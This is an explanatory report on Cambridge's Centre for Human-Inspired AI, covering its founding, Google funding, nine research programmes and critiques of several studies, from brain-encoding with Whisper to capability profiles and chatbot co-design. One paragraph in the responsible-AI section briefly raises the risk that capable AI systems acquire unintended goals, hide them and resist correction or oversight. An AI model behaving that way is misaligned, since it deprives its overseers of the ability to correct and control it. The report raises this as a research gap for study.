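# Research themes of the Cambridge Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence

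## The centre, its nine programmes and its founding claim

The University of Cambridge founded the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) in 2022. Its founders use "human-inspired AI" to mean AI that draws on knowledge of human cognition, social life, creativity and biology as well as on computing. The centre now runs nine research programmes, on subjects from machine learning to climate policy, and teaches a master's degree and a doctorate.

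CHIA's *About Us* page justifies the centre by claiming that AI could help with poverty, pandemics, wars and natural disasters, but "will need to become more human to unlock this potential". People at the centre approach this idea in quite different ways. Some build or test AI using ideas from the study of the mind, some start from what users value and decide, and some think human likeness is the wrong goal. Many of these people have much looser ties to the centre than the phrase "CHIA research" suggests.

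### Founding, leadership and funding

The University launched CHIA on 12 July 2022. Craig Brierley's announcement, *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI* (2022), quoted the director, Anna Korhonen, who argued that new technologies have brought harm as well as benefit and that AI will probably do the same. Korhonen proposed putting people at the centre of every stage of the work, from basic research to commercialisation and policymaking. The centre formally opened on 8 February 2023. According to CHIA's *Official launch event* (2023), the panel that day included speakers from Google, Microsoft Research and the drug company GSK, which suggests the kind of partners the centre hoped for.

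Three academics from very different departments set up the centre, and the University of Cambridge's *Placing humans at the centre of Artificial Intelligence* describes their backgrounds. Korhonen works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and runs the Language Technology Lab in the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages. Per Ola Kristensson, an engineer, designs interactive systems, including text entry for nonspeaking people with motor disabilities. John Suckling is a physicist who analyses brain images in the Department of Psychiatry. All three still help to run the centre, Korhonen as director and the other two as co-directors. Jenny Gibson, a professor of psychology and education, has joined them as a third co-director. Ramit Debnath, who studies climate and collective behaviour, became executive director in March 2026, having been deputy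 director (CHIA, 2026). The associate directors are Fumiya Iida, Mateja Jamnik and Hatice Gunes.

In November 2023 CHIA and two established Cambridge centres became part of a new body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The other two are the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the ethics and social effects of AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. CHIA's *Launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity* calls the institute an "umbrella structure", under which each centre continues its own work, and the institute's *About* page still lists the same three. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* described a clear division of work at the time, in which CHIA handles the technical development of AI and the other two centres look at what technology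 does to society. CHIA has not kept strictly to that division. In March 2026, for example, researchers affiliated with it gave policy advice in a report calling for safety standards for AI toys.

Google was the centre's first funding partner. The University announced the arrangement on 17 October 2023, according to its listing *Research underway in the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, and the full text appears in the Department of Engineering's *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research*. The arrangement has two parts. The first is a multi-year research agreement between Google and the University as a whole, which covers joint projects in areas such as climate, sustainability, and AI ethics and safety. The second is a grant to CHIA itself, which supports research on responsible AI, robotics, human-machine interaction, healthcare, economic sustainability and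 climate change, and funds PhD students from underrepresented groups.

The grant is "unrestricted", which normally means that the recipient decides how to spend it, so Google was not commissioning particular studies. The University did not say how large the grant was, whether it had an end date or who owns the results of joint projects, and the student newspaper Varsity reported no sum either. The two sides also knew each other well. Zoubin Ghahramani, the Google DeepMind vice-president who led the expansion of the partnership, is a Cambridge professor of information engineering and had sat on the panel at CHIA's opening eight months before. None of this shows that Google has steered the research, but the published terms are not detailed enough to rule it out.

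CHIA later added a master's course and a doctorate. CHIA's *MPhil in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* describes the master's as nine months of full-time study, with a core module on human-inspired AI, four electives and a dissertation of up to 15,000 words. The doctorate takes four years. CHIA's first students came from more than 16 countries, and a second cohort arrived in October 2026.

### The nine programmes

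The current list is on CHIA's *Research* page. An April 2024 version listed only six programmes, so comparing the two shows roughly what the centre has added.

| Programme | What it studies | In April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of Human-Inspired AI | Machine learning, language and speech processing, computer vision and robotics that draw on knowledge of human intelligence | "Fundamental Human-Level AI" |
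| Responsible AI | Fairness, explanation, privacy, security and human oversight | Same name |
| Social and Interactive AI | Conversation between people and machines, in speech or text | Same name |
| Cognitive AI | Human-like learning, reasoning and perception in machines | Same name |
| Creative AI | Systems that support, extend or automate the making of music, literature and art | Same name |
| AI for Health | Diagnosis, treatment, medical discovery and the management of illness | "Health and Global AI" |
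| AI for Sustainability | Uses of AI against environmental, social and economic problems | Absent |
| AI for Education | Learning, teaching and development from early childhood to adulthood | Absent |
| AI for Global Development | Uses of AI in public services, crisis response, livelihoods and health, especially for underserved populations | Only the word "Global" in the health programme's title |

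Education and Sustainability are additions. Global Development is in effect one too, because the old "Health and Global AI" programme's description was almost entirely about health and now appears, nearly unchanged, under AI for Health. The list may also have changed before April 2024, which was almost two years after the launch.

Brierley's launch announcement had already named healthcare, education, climate science and economic sustainability as problems AI could help with. The people available to lead the work seem to have changed since then. Between the two versions of the centre's staff page, Gibson, whose field is education, rose from associate director to co-director, and Debnath, whose field is climate, rose from the steering committee to executive director. The programmes may well have been chosen to match their fields.

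One change of name looks more interesting, because "human-level" describes how well a system performs and "human-inspired" describes where its ideas come from, which are different ambitions. But the description is otherwise word for word the same, so the renaming may reflect a tidier label more than a new research plan. Other old wording has aged. The Social and Interactive AI entry still has the 2024 sentence saying that the best conversational systems lack flexibility and an understanding of the social world, which is a risky claim to leave unchanged for two and a half years in this field.

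Debnath's Collective Intelligence and Design group is the most visible part of the sustainability programme. According to CHIA's (2026) profile of the group, heatwaves, floods and droughts increasingly interact with one another and with energy and food systems, and the researchers combine AI, environmental data and studies of human behaviour to help societies plan for these "compound risks". They study everyday individual choices as well as cities and global systems. They do some of this work through a joint laboratory with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and in November 2026 CHIA (2026) announced a three-year agreement with a Caltech policy centre that adds plans for student exchanges. CHIA's separate *Climate and AI* page, which is not one of the nine programmes, sets out a more conventional engineering agenda of energy efficiency and better climate models.

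The Creative AI programme's motto is that it supports human creativity, but the text below it includes systems that automate the creative process and make art without human involvement. In the University's 2023 account of the new institute, Korhonen wanted AI to enhance human experience and not replace it. Events connected with the programme have addressed both sides. CHIA's *Making visual art/work in the AI era* (July 2023) brought artists, designers and developers together to discuss data ownership, the loss of human work and the new practices that AI makes possible. In a more recent talk, the Centre for Music and Science's *CHIA seminar*, Cătălina Cangea of Google DeepMind demonstrated tools with which a musician builds a whole song by conversing with an AI "producer", and argued that such tools leave the musician in charge.

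### Who does "CHIA research"

CHIA has few academic staff of its own. In November 2026 its staff list had eleven names, three of them directors. The others included Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI; Ariel Goldstein, who works on cognitive science and AI; and Malak Sadek, who directs the master's course and studies how to involve people in designing AI. CHIA also lists a steering committee of 29 and a further 23 affiliated fellows, most of whom have their main posts elsewhere.

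CHIA works as a hub, and most of the laboratories it features belong to other departments. Its *Responsible AI* page, for example, features two groups: Bhatt's Trustworthy AI Lab, which is the centre's own, and the Machine Learning Group led by Adrian Weller, which is part of the Department of Engineering. The *AI for Education* page features Gibson's Play & Communication Lab, a group with roots in developmental psychology that also studies autism and language disorders. When CHIA launched, the Centre for Music and Science, in the music faculty, said it was happy to be included and to contribute its own perspective. Under the rules in CHIA's *PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, each student needs a supervisor from a list of eleven and may add another from a longer list of people across the University.

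A "CHIA study" can come from the centre's own staff, such as Bhatt or Sadek, from a laboratory that one of the directors runs in a home department, such as Korhonen's language lab, or from an affiliated researcher. The centre lists affiliated researchers, but their posts and laboratories belong to other departments or institutions. José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke, who both work on how to measure AI's abilities, are affiliated researchers. Debnath fits two of these descriptions, as a member of staff whose Cambridge Collective Intelligence & Design group also operates outside CHIA.

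The distinction affects how much credit the centre can take. An important finding by an affiliated researcher may be much better evidence of Cambridge's strength than of CHIA's, because CHIA's money and founding idea may have played no part in it. This report therefore states each study's tie to the centre from here on. Staff membership is not always clear either. The *Umang Bhatt* page at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes Bhatt's Cambridge post in the past tense, but CHIA's *Umang Bhatt* page uses the present tense and CHIA's November 2026 list still includes Bhatt. This report counts Bhatt as staff.

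### Three readings of "more human"

The centre has worded its founding claim in several ways. In the 2022 launch announcement, it said AI had to "embrace its human origins" to become responsible, transparent and inclusive. On its home page in November 2026, it says AI must better understand human "intelligence, values and needs" to serve humanity. These similar statements contain at least three claims, since understanding human intelligence and understanding human needs would require quite different research.

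One claim is that AI should learn from the human mind. The Cognitive AI programme adopts this view and aims to give machines human-like learning, reasoning and perception, partly because such machines should be better at working out what people intend, and so at working with them. This can be tested. If systems built without any help from cognitive science come to infer people's intentions just as well, the claim is wrong, at least about what AI needs.

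A different claim is that AI should be designed around people. Korhonen asked in 2023 why people should adapt to the needs of AI when AI should be adapting to theirs. An example from the same interview is the work of Aleesha Hamid, a CHIA doctoral student whose algorithms improve "eye typing", in which people who cannot move or speak freely write by looking at letters. Her work began with a cousin who had a severe brain injury. The algorithm has to suit the person using it, which one can check by watching that person type, but it does not have to resemble a mind in any respect.

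The remaining claim is that AI should be judged by what it does for people, however little it resembles them. On this view, a flood forecast that saves lives is good AI even if nothing in the model resembles human thought, and a human-like chatbot that leaves its users worse off is bad AI. This claim fits the centre's stated principle of advancing AI "for the benefit of humanity", but it contradicts the sentence about AI needing to become more human. It still has support inside the centre. Bhatt co-wrote a 2026 article in *Science* arguing that tests of AI should stop treating human-like intelligence as the goal.

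The vagueness is useful because the centre needs a slogan that both a roboticist and a musicologist can accept. It recruits from all six of the University's Schools, according to the directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities. But the vagueness also makes the slogan hard to refute, because a success under any of the three readings looks like a success for the whole idea. Evidence that users like a carefully designed tool does not show that AI should imitate the brain, and a model that closely matches brain data may not be useful to anyone.

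CHIA uses the phrase "human-compatible" in the descriptions of both its degrees, next to "human-centred" and "responsible", but does not define it there. A workable definition is AI that people can understand, question and rely on to the right extent, so that it adds to their abilities instead of weakening them. This is close to the sense used in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Bhatt as its last author. The paper is about overreliance on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about serious errors in high-stakes decisions and about people losing skills they no longer practise. Some of the causes they examine lie in the models and the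 design of the products, and others in users' biases, so making a model more human-like would not by itself solve the problem.

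## Human cognition as a source and a measure for AI

The Cognitive AI programme seeks to develop human-like machines because they could better "interpret the aims and intentions of humans", according to CHIA's *Cognitive AI* page. CHIA says this would benefit tutoring and personalised healthcare, for example, because people and computers interact closely in both.

Tutoring shows why it is attractive to base AI on human cognition. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and the denominators separately. Software that has only the right answer can mark this wrong, but software that also has a model of how children think about fractions can identify the rule the pupil followed and correct it. Similarly, people making ordinary requests leave out most of what they mean and expect the listener to work it out. A machine that reasoned roughly as the speaker does would be better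 able to do this. People also learn a lot from a few examples, and copying that ability would be useful wherever data are scarce.

The same programme has a strand called "AI for neuroscience", which uses AI to study the brain and conditions such as autism and dementia. AI might help to explain the brain even if cognitive science doesn't improve AI, and vice versa. Given how CHIA introduces the programme, it is a little odd that the three laboratories it features under Cognitive AI mostly don't try to build human-like machines. Zoe Kourtzi's laboratory studies how people perceive structure in the world, Ariel Goldstein's compares computational models with brain data, and a third, called CAPAIBLE, measures what AI systems can do.

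### Predicting the brain from a speech model

Goldstein's research is a good example of using AI to explain the brain. In *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space...* (2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour, Goldstein and colleagues studied four epilepsy patients in a New York hospital. Doctors had placed electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains to monitor their illness. The researchers recorded day and night while the patients talked with family, friends and staff, and collected about 50 hours of listening and 50 hours of speaking, 520,209 words in total.

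1. The researchers transcribed the conversations and matched each word to the brain signal at that moment, to within about 20 milliseconds.
2. They fed the same recordings and transcripts into Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and copied out its internal activity for each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. "Speech vectors" came from the part of Whisper that processes sound, and "language vectors" from the part that produces words. They compressed each vector to 50 numbers.
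3. For each electrode they fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights b that best turn the vector x into the brain signal: predicted signal = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅₀x₅₀. They repeated this for 161 time points, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after.
4. They fitted the weights on nine-tenths of a patient's recordings, predicted the signal in the remaining tenth, and rotated until they had tested every part. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real signal, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

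The correlations mostly ran from 0.2 to 0.5. While patients spoke, speech vectors predicted the signal at 274 of the 644 usable electrodes, and language vectors at 154. Speech vectors worked best in areas that handle sound and movement, and language vectors in areas such as Broca's area, which has long been linked to language. When patients spoke, the match with language vectors peaked about half a second before the word, and the match with speech vectors about a fifth of a second before it. When they listened, the match with speech vectors peaked first.

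This is impressive for unscripted conversations, but a correlation of 0.5 means the prediction accounts for a quarter of the signal's variation, since that share is the square of the correlation. In Broca's area the language vectors reached only about 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict, so these figures may understate the match.

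Goldstein and colleagues offer two interpretations. Whisper and the brain may use different codes, with the regression learning to translate between them, or they may share principles of computation. The researchers lean towards shared principles, partly because such a simple regression works so well. The first, more modest interpretation seems safer, because they got similar results from GPT-2, an older model that processes only text. An earlier study, *Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?*, compared GPT-2 with a model trained on sound alone. Both predicted activity in the auditory cortex, and most of what they explained came from contextual information that they shared. Quite different models can therefore match the brain because they all keep track of context, which doesn't make any of them brain-like. A match also doesn't show that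 a model learned as people do, and Whisper was trained on far more speech than any child hears.

The study also can't show that brain data would improve AI, because nobody used brain data to train Whisper. If anything, its results suggest otherwise. OpenAI built Whisper without the units linguists use, such as phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and parts of speech, yet its vectors predicted brain activity better than lists of those units did. The comparison gives Whisper some advantage, because the lists covered sound and grammar but not meaning. Still, the researchers could identify phonemes from Whisper's speech vectors with 54% accuracy, against 4% by chance, so the model had learned some linguistic structure without being given it.

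CHIA can't take much credit for the study, which appears to predate Goldstein's Cambridge post. The journal received the paper in June 2024. It gives Goldstein's address at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which lists the paper among its own research. Google Research's *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* also presents the findings as Google's. Goldstein's CHIA laboratory has continued this line of research, using electrode and speech recordings to study how the brain represents concepts.

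### The case against human likeness

Other researchers linked to the centre want to stop treating human likeness as the goal. They criticise the idea behind the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Usually, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how little attention this got. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a newer model has since passed in Finland, but the result depended partly on the judges. Some knew the local subject matter well but still guessed wrong because their ideas of what AI can do were out of date, which makes the test a poor measure of the machine.

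In August 2026 Science published "The next Turing tests: Reimagining conceptions and measures of AI", by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins, Lucy Cheke, Laura Weidinger, Umang Bhatt, Thomas Griffiths and Stephen Cave. Bhatt is on CHIA's staff, and Hernández-Orallo and Cheke are affiliated researchers. According to CHIA's summary, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. People talk as if AI were moving up a single scale on which humans occupy one point. The article proposes judging AI from three standpoints instead.

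Diversity concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths, weaknesses and behaviour for a particular role. A system that reads X-rays and one that helps people practise French need different abilities, so a hospital or a school would learn very little from ranking both on one scale.

Partnership is about whether people become more capable by working with AI, including over the long run. A homework assistant could answer every question correctly and still fail this standard if pupils stopped thinking for themselves.

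Systemicity means looking at the effects on society as a whole. An AI that writes excellent job applications helps the first person to use it, but once every applicant has it, employers may have more to read and find it harder to choose between applicants.

The article shares its name with a conference at King's College, Cambridge, in October 2025. The programme in King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025) lists six of the seven authors, all but Bhatt, as organisers or speakers. In *From Imitation to Insight*, Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl drew five kinds of measurement from the conference's second day: how a system reaches its answers, how efficiently it learns, whether it can work out causes, how it affects people's well-being and safety, and how much energy it uses. Villegas Moreno and Broestl are doctoral students at CHIA.

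Much of that list comes from the study of human minds. One proposal was to look at response times and error patterns, which psychologists use to work out how people think. Another was to copy how children explore unfamiliar surroundings. So the conference kept the human mind as a guide to testing and mainly dropped the idea that fooling a judge is an achievement.

Hernández-Orallo's *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020) went further, arguing that machines should replace people both as the standard to imitate and as the judges. The Science article includes people again, but as those AI should benefit. This is an improvement, since it is hard to see why anyone should care about a measure of AI that leaves people out entirely.

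The article is open to reasonable objections. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points out that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of the problem of AI and never planned to run it as an experiment. Practical contests became prominent only in the 1990s, so some of the blame belongs to those contests and not to Turing. Comparing AI with people also has uses that the three standpoints don't replace. For example, a government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI can do as well as a person, even if replacing people is a bad goal.

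The larger difficulty is that effects on skills or on society may take years to appear, while AI companies replace their models every few months. By the time a good study of partnership is finished, the model being studied may be obsolete. Diversity is easier to measure, and Hernández-Orallo and Cheke's laboratory already has a method for it.

### How to build a capability profile

CAPAIBLE, short for Cognition And Predictability in AI Behaviour Laboratory for Evaluation, borrows its methods from cognitive science and measurement theory. One of its projects, Animal AI, uses a comparative approach to study how AI handles a physical environment. The laboratory's leaders also helped develop the most detailed capability profiles to date, which describe a system on many separate scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues,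 2025) introduced the method, and a revised version appeared in Nature under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and "mind modelling", which means working out what others believe and want. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which also make it harder. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and three example questions for every level. In one kind of question, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

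Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus at least as well as they had agreed with one another. The researchers then used GPT-4o's ratings to check whether the benchmarks measure what their makers intended, and none fully did. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning depended on knowledge of applied and social science.

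To profile a model, the researchers run it on the questions and plot its success rate against difficulty, one scale at a time. For natural science, they use only questions on which no other scale has a higher rating, so that natural science is the main obstacle. They then fit an S-shaped curve, on which the model's chance of success at level d is roughly 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))). Here a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls.

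Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science in this way and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3. The ability score therefore depends much less than an ordinary benchmark score on which questions the test contains.

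They profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Overall scores ranged from 10% to 84%. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands helps predict whether the model will succeed. Zhou and colleagues give R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, one of DeepSeek's smaller models, an ability of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning, which is finding a general pattern in examples. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, so the model should succeed, and it gets 90.5% right. A typical question from the hard version of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems, demands about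 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right. The model can do mathematics up to a certain level, which the two percentages alone would not make clear.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. A model with an ability of 4.5 should have a better than even chance against a demand of 4, yet this one fails nearly seven times in eight. Some of the demands are at level 5, which may explain some of the failures, but a question that is hard in several ways at once is probably harder than its level on any single scale would indicate. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, makes the same criticism of how the method calculates abilities.

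For serious predictions, the researchers therefore train a small statistical program for each AI model instead of comparing the numbers by eye. The program learns from the model's past results how combinations of demands affect success. The researchers measure how well it separates future successes from failures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average, weighted towards the stronger models, was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

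Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the method, claims "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be a misreading. The score for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, measured on the separation scale, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. Profiles are useful for deciding which model to try on a job, but a hospital would want stronger evidence before relying on one.

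The profiles also became outdated quickly. The follow-up examined 21 models and found that the best had passed level 5 in every group of abilities, although the test has no questions rated above 5. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but someone has to write harder questions. The follow-up also returned to a human comparison, using 13- and 14-year-old pupils to give the levels some meaning.

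It is unclear how much of this work is CHIA's. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says Cambridge led the study and names five of the University's units, but not CHIA. Hernández-Orallo's main Cambridge post is at one of the five, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### The objection from current AI

General-purpose language models now do research-level mathematics, though nobody designed them from a theory of how mathematicians think. Their developers relied mainly on more data, more computing power and training that rewards correct answers. Whisper is a similar example in speech, one of the Fundamentals programme's subjects. If CHIA's founding claim means that AI must work more like a mind to become more capable, it looks weak.

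AI has borrowed from the study of minds all along, but that doesn't show that further borrowing would help now. Neurons inspired artificial neural networks, and training by reward draws heavily on research into how animals learn, but these examples are old. Language models may also absorb human thought from the writing they learn from, but if they can do that by themselves, they have little need for a research centre to help them.

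CHIA's better reply is that its argument was about understanding people, not mathematics. A proof is either right or wrong, so developers can reward a model for each correct one. They often have no such way to check whether a model has understood what a worried patient wants to know, and the patient may not be sure either. A good theory of how people think might be much more useful where developers can't easily reward the right answer.

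The evidence so far somewhat weakens this reply too. Reasoning models improved at mind modelling without any theory of mind built in, and Microsoft reports that they have also become better at interpreting what users intend. But the original test had only about 300 questions that required mind modelling, and puzzles like the one about Sally's marble have a right answer, which real conversations often lack. None of these studies ran a fair trial, which would compare a system designed around a theory of human reasoning with an equally recent general-purpose model to see which better understood what real people wanted.

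There is a stronger case for using cognitive science to test AI. Zhou and colleagues drew their scales from research on human and animal abilities, and the scales predicted the behaviour of machines fairly well. They had to be selective, and they judged that familiar ideas from human psychology, such as working memory and processing speed, reveal little about AI. Villegas Moreno and colleagues report another example from the 2025 conference, where Griffiths explained that a model often does better when the wording of the correct answer or the type of task is common in its training data. They recommend testing models on pairs of tasks that differ only in this respect, much as a psychologist would design an experiment on people.

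## Designing AI around people's values and decisions

An AI system can understand people well and still serve somebody else's interests. Suppose a doctors' surgery wants a chatbot to handle appointment requests. The developers may want short conversations because they are cheap to run, while a patient with an embarrassing symptom may mostly want to know who will read the messages. To find this out, the developers need to ask patients, preferably before they build anything.

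People who have to live with a system have some claim to a say in it, even where developers would have guessed their wishes correctly, and developers often guess wrongly. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, collected examples such as voice systems that recognise women's speech less accurately, and users who reported having to sound "intentionally white" to be understood. Ordinary testing on a wider range of voices would probably have caught both problems, so these examples don't show that users must join the design team. The case for including users is stronger on questions with no right answer to test against, such as how much a chatbot should ask about a patient's symptoms before it offers an appointment.

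### What CHIA asks of responsible AI

In its Responsible AI programme, CHIA wants AI systems to be secure, safe, reliable and reproducible, and to have human oversight. People should know when they are dealing with an AI, what its limits are and why it reached a decision. Systems should also be accessible and free of bias, involve people "throughout their life cycle", and benefit other living beings and future generations. CHIA considers responsibility most critical in sensitive work such as medical and legal decisions.

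The items on the list are all hard to object to, but CHIA doesn't explain what to do when two of them conflict. For example, checking a system for racial bias usually requires data on people's race, which some people would rather keep private.

The programme's published text does not address the risk that capable AI systems pursue aims of their own. Many AI safety researchers worry that training can give a system a goal its developers never intended, and that a capable system might hide that goal or resist correction. CHIA does ask for safety and human oversight, and both would matter here. But overseeing a system that is trying to escape oversight is much harder than getting a system to explain a legal decision, and the text does not distinguish the two problems. Much of the work on this risk is technical, and CHIA covers the technical side of AI in its joint institute with the Centre for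 the Study of Existential Risk, so the risk does not belong to that centre alone.

The Social and Interactive AI programme covers conversation, emotion, robots and tools for communication. The Centre's *Social and Interactive AI* page argues that machines should learn to recognise human emotions and "express them appropriately", and lists healthcare, education, entertainment and advertising as uses. Advertising is an awkward inclusion because a system that detects loneliness could use the information to comfort someone or to sell them something, and the page has no guidance on who should control that choice.

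Some designs in this programme are much easier to judge than others. Per Ola Kristensson's laboratory tries to make people more efficient and expressive when they use computers. Researchers can test a tool such as the eye-typing system described earlier by counting words per minute and errors. Hatice Gunes's laboratory works on socially and emotionally intelligent robots that adapt to a person over a long period. A user may like such a robot without being any better off, so good ratings alone can't show that it works.

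### Sadek's co-design framework

Malak Sadek directs CHIA's Human Interactions, Values and Experiences with Conversational AI (HIVE CAI) Lab, which studies how developers build values into chatbots and how those values affect users. The lab's main project so far is the Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent (VSCA) Framework, a co-design process for teams that make chatbots and voice assistants. Sadek developed the framework as a doctoral student at Imperial College London, while also holding a fellowship at CHIA.

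The participants form two groups. One is the team responsible for the chatbot, including its designers, developers and managers. The other consists of outsiders, such as future users, subject experts and members of the public. In each of three activities the groups first work separately and then combine their results. For the surgery's chatbot, the process might go like this:

1. The team writes down what the technology can do, using metaphors where the outsiders might not follow. The outsiders write short stories about using the chatbot, such as a patient asking about a rash while sitting on a crowded bus. Together they match the stories to the capabilities, and discuss any that are left over.
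2. The outsiders work out which values lie behind the matched stories, whether each came from the team or from them, and which matter most. Privacy would presumably rank high for the patient on the bus. The team turns the matches into design requirements, each of which names a use, a capability and a value. Everyone then discusses the conflicts and changes the requirements until they agree on which to keep.
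3. Both groups draw flowcharts of sample conversations, using standard patterns of dialogue. They act out each other's versions and discuss differences in content, tone and personality.

The participants end up with a set of matched stories and capabilities, an agreed list of requirements, and a prototype made up of flowcharts, notes and a transcript of the acted conversation. Sadek and colleagues wanted developers to use these directly, because developers often see work on values as an extra burden.

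Using stories is sensible. If a developer asks patients whether they value privacy, nearly all will say yes, which doesn't help much with the design. The story about the bus leads to a specific requirement, perhaps that the chatbot should never read a message aloud without asking.

A bigger problem is that the process ends with a script. Agreeing on a script settles most of what an older chatbot will say, because it follows a flowchart, but a chatbot built on a large language model generates its own replies and may depart from the script as soon as a patient asks something unexpected. Sadek and colleagues left the effect of large language models to future work, which is a serious gap now that so many chatbots use them.

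### The 50% and 60% figures

HIVE CAI Lab's research agenda, *Human Interactions, Values, and Experiences with Conversational AI*, reports that users rated VSCA prototypes 50% better aligned with their creators' intended values than a control prototype, and 60% better aligned with the users' own values. The toolkit's website, VSCA Framework's *Design Conversational AI that Aligns with People's Values*, gives the same figures but describes them as what users "felt".

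*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2025), the academic version, appeared in the International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction. Its abstract reports that the framework, evaluated through workshops, interviews and a comparative survey, made creators more sensitive to values and produced prototypes that embodied them. The abstract doesn't include either percentage. The laboratory and the website don't give the number of people surveyed, the rating scale or a margin of error, so the figures remain unconfirmed.

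A claim like "50% better" depends on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, an increase from 2 to 3 is a 50% improvement. If the researchers had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4, the same responses would have given an increase from 1 to 2, or 100%.

The 2023 paper describes the researchers' plan for the survey. They would turn the conversation acted out in the workshop into a script, and an independent designer would write another from the same brief without using the framework. The chatbot's target users would then rate how well each script reflected the values that had emerged in the workshop, and how well it reflected their own. If the researchers kept to this plan, the 50% figure is not very surprising, because the workshop participants had spent their time discussing those values and the independent designer had not. The 60% figure is more interesting, because the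 raters could judge the scripts against their own values.

It is also unclear what the framework was compared with. Sadek's project page at Imperial describes the control as a prototype that was also designed collaboratively, but without the framework. Better results than that prototype would be good evidence for the framework's particular activities. If the control was instead the work of a designer alone, better results might show only that talking to users helps, whatever the method.

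The laboratory describes the toolkit as "field-tested" and refers to "deployments", with participants from one-person start-ups to Amazon. According to the project page, these industry practitioners used it in workshops to prototype a chatbot for a fictional case. This is a reasonable way to test a design method, but it doesn't test how a finished chatbot treats its users. Sadek and colleagues also expected few participants because the workshops are time-consuming, and they acknowledged that all of their studies had a European bias.

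### Choosing when AI should give advice

Umang Bhatt studies decision support, where a system offers information or advice and a person makes the final decision. One radiologist may read chest X-rays better with an AI prediction, while another may do better with a senior colleague's opinion or with no help at all. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns which kind of help suits each person. The paper's 2025 conference version lists Bhatt's affiliations as New York University and the Alan Turing Institute, not CHIA.

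Modiste starts with no information about the person. It treats the task as a "contextual bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing them.

1. A case x arrives, such as a picture to identify. Modiste chooses a form of support A, which might be nothing, a model's prediction or a summary of other people's answers.
2. The person decides, and Modiste records 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.
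3. Modiste updates r_A(x), its estimate of the chance that this person will get a case like x wrong with support A. All the estimates start at 0.5. The more successful version of the tool averages the person's mistakes on the most similar earlier cases.
4. For the next case, Modiste picks the support with the lowest r_A(x), with an adjustment that makes it try different options while it is still learning.

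The researchers first tested Modiste on simulated people, whose strengths and weaknesses they copied from 20 real participants. For those who needed different help with different pictures in an image task, Modiste's error rate was 8 percentage points above the best achievable. The error rate was 15 points above the best achievable with a policy based on what suited most people, and 27 points above it with a policy of always showing other people's answers.

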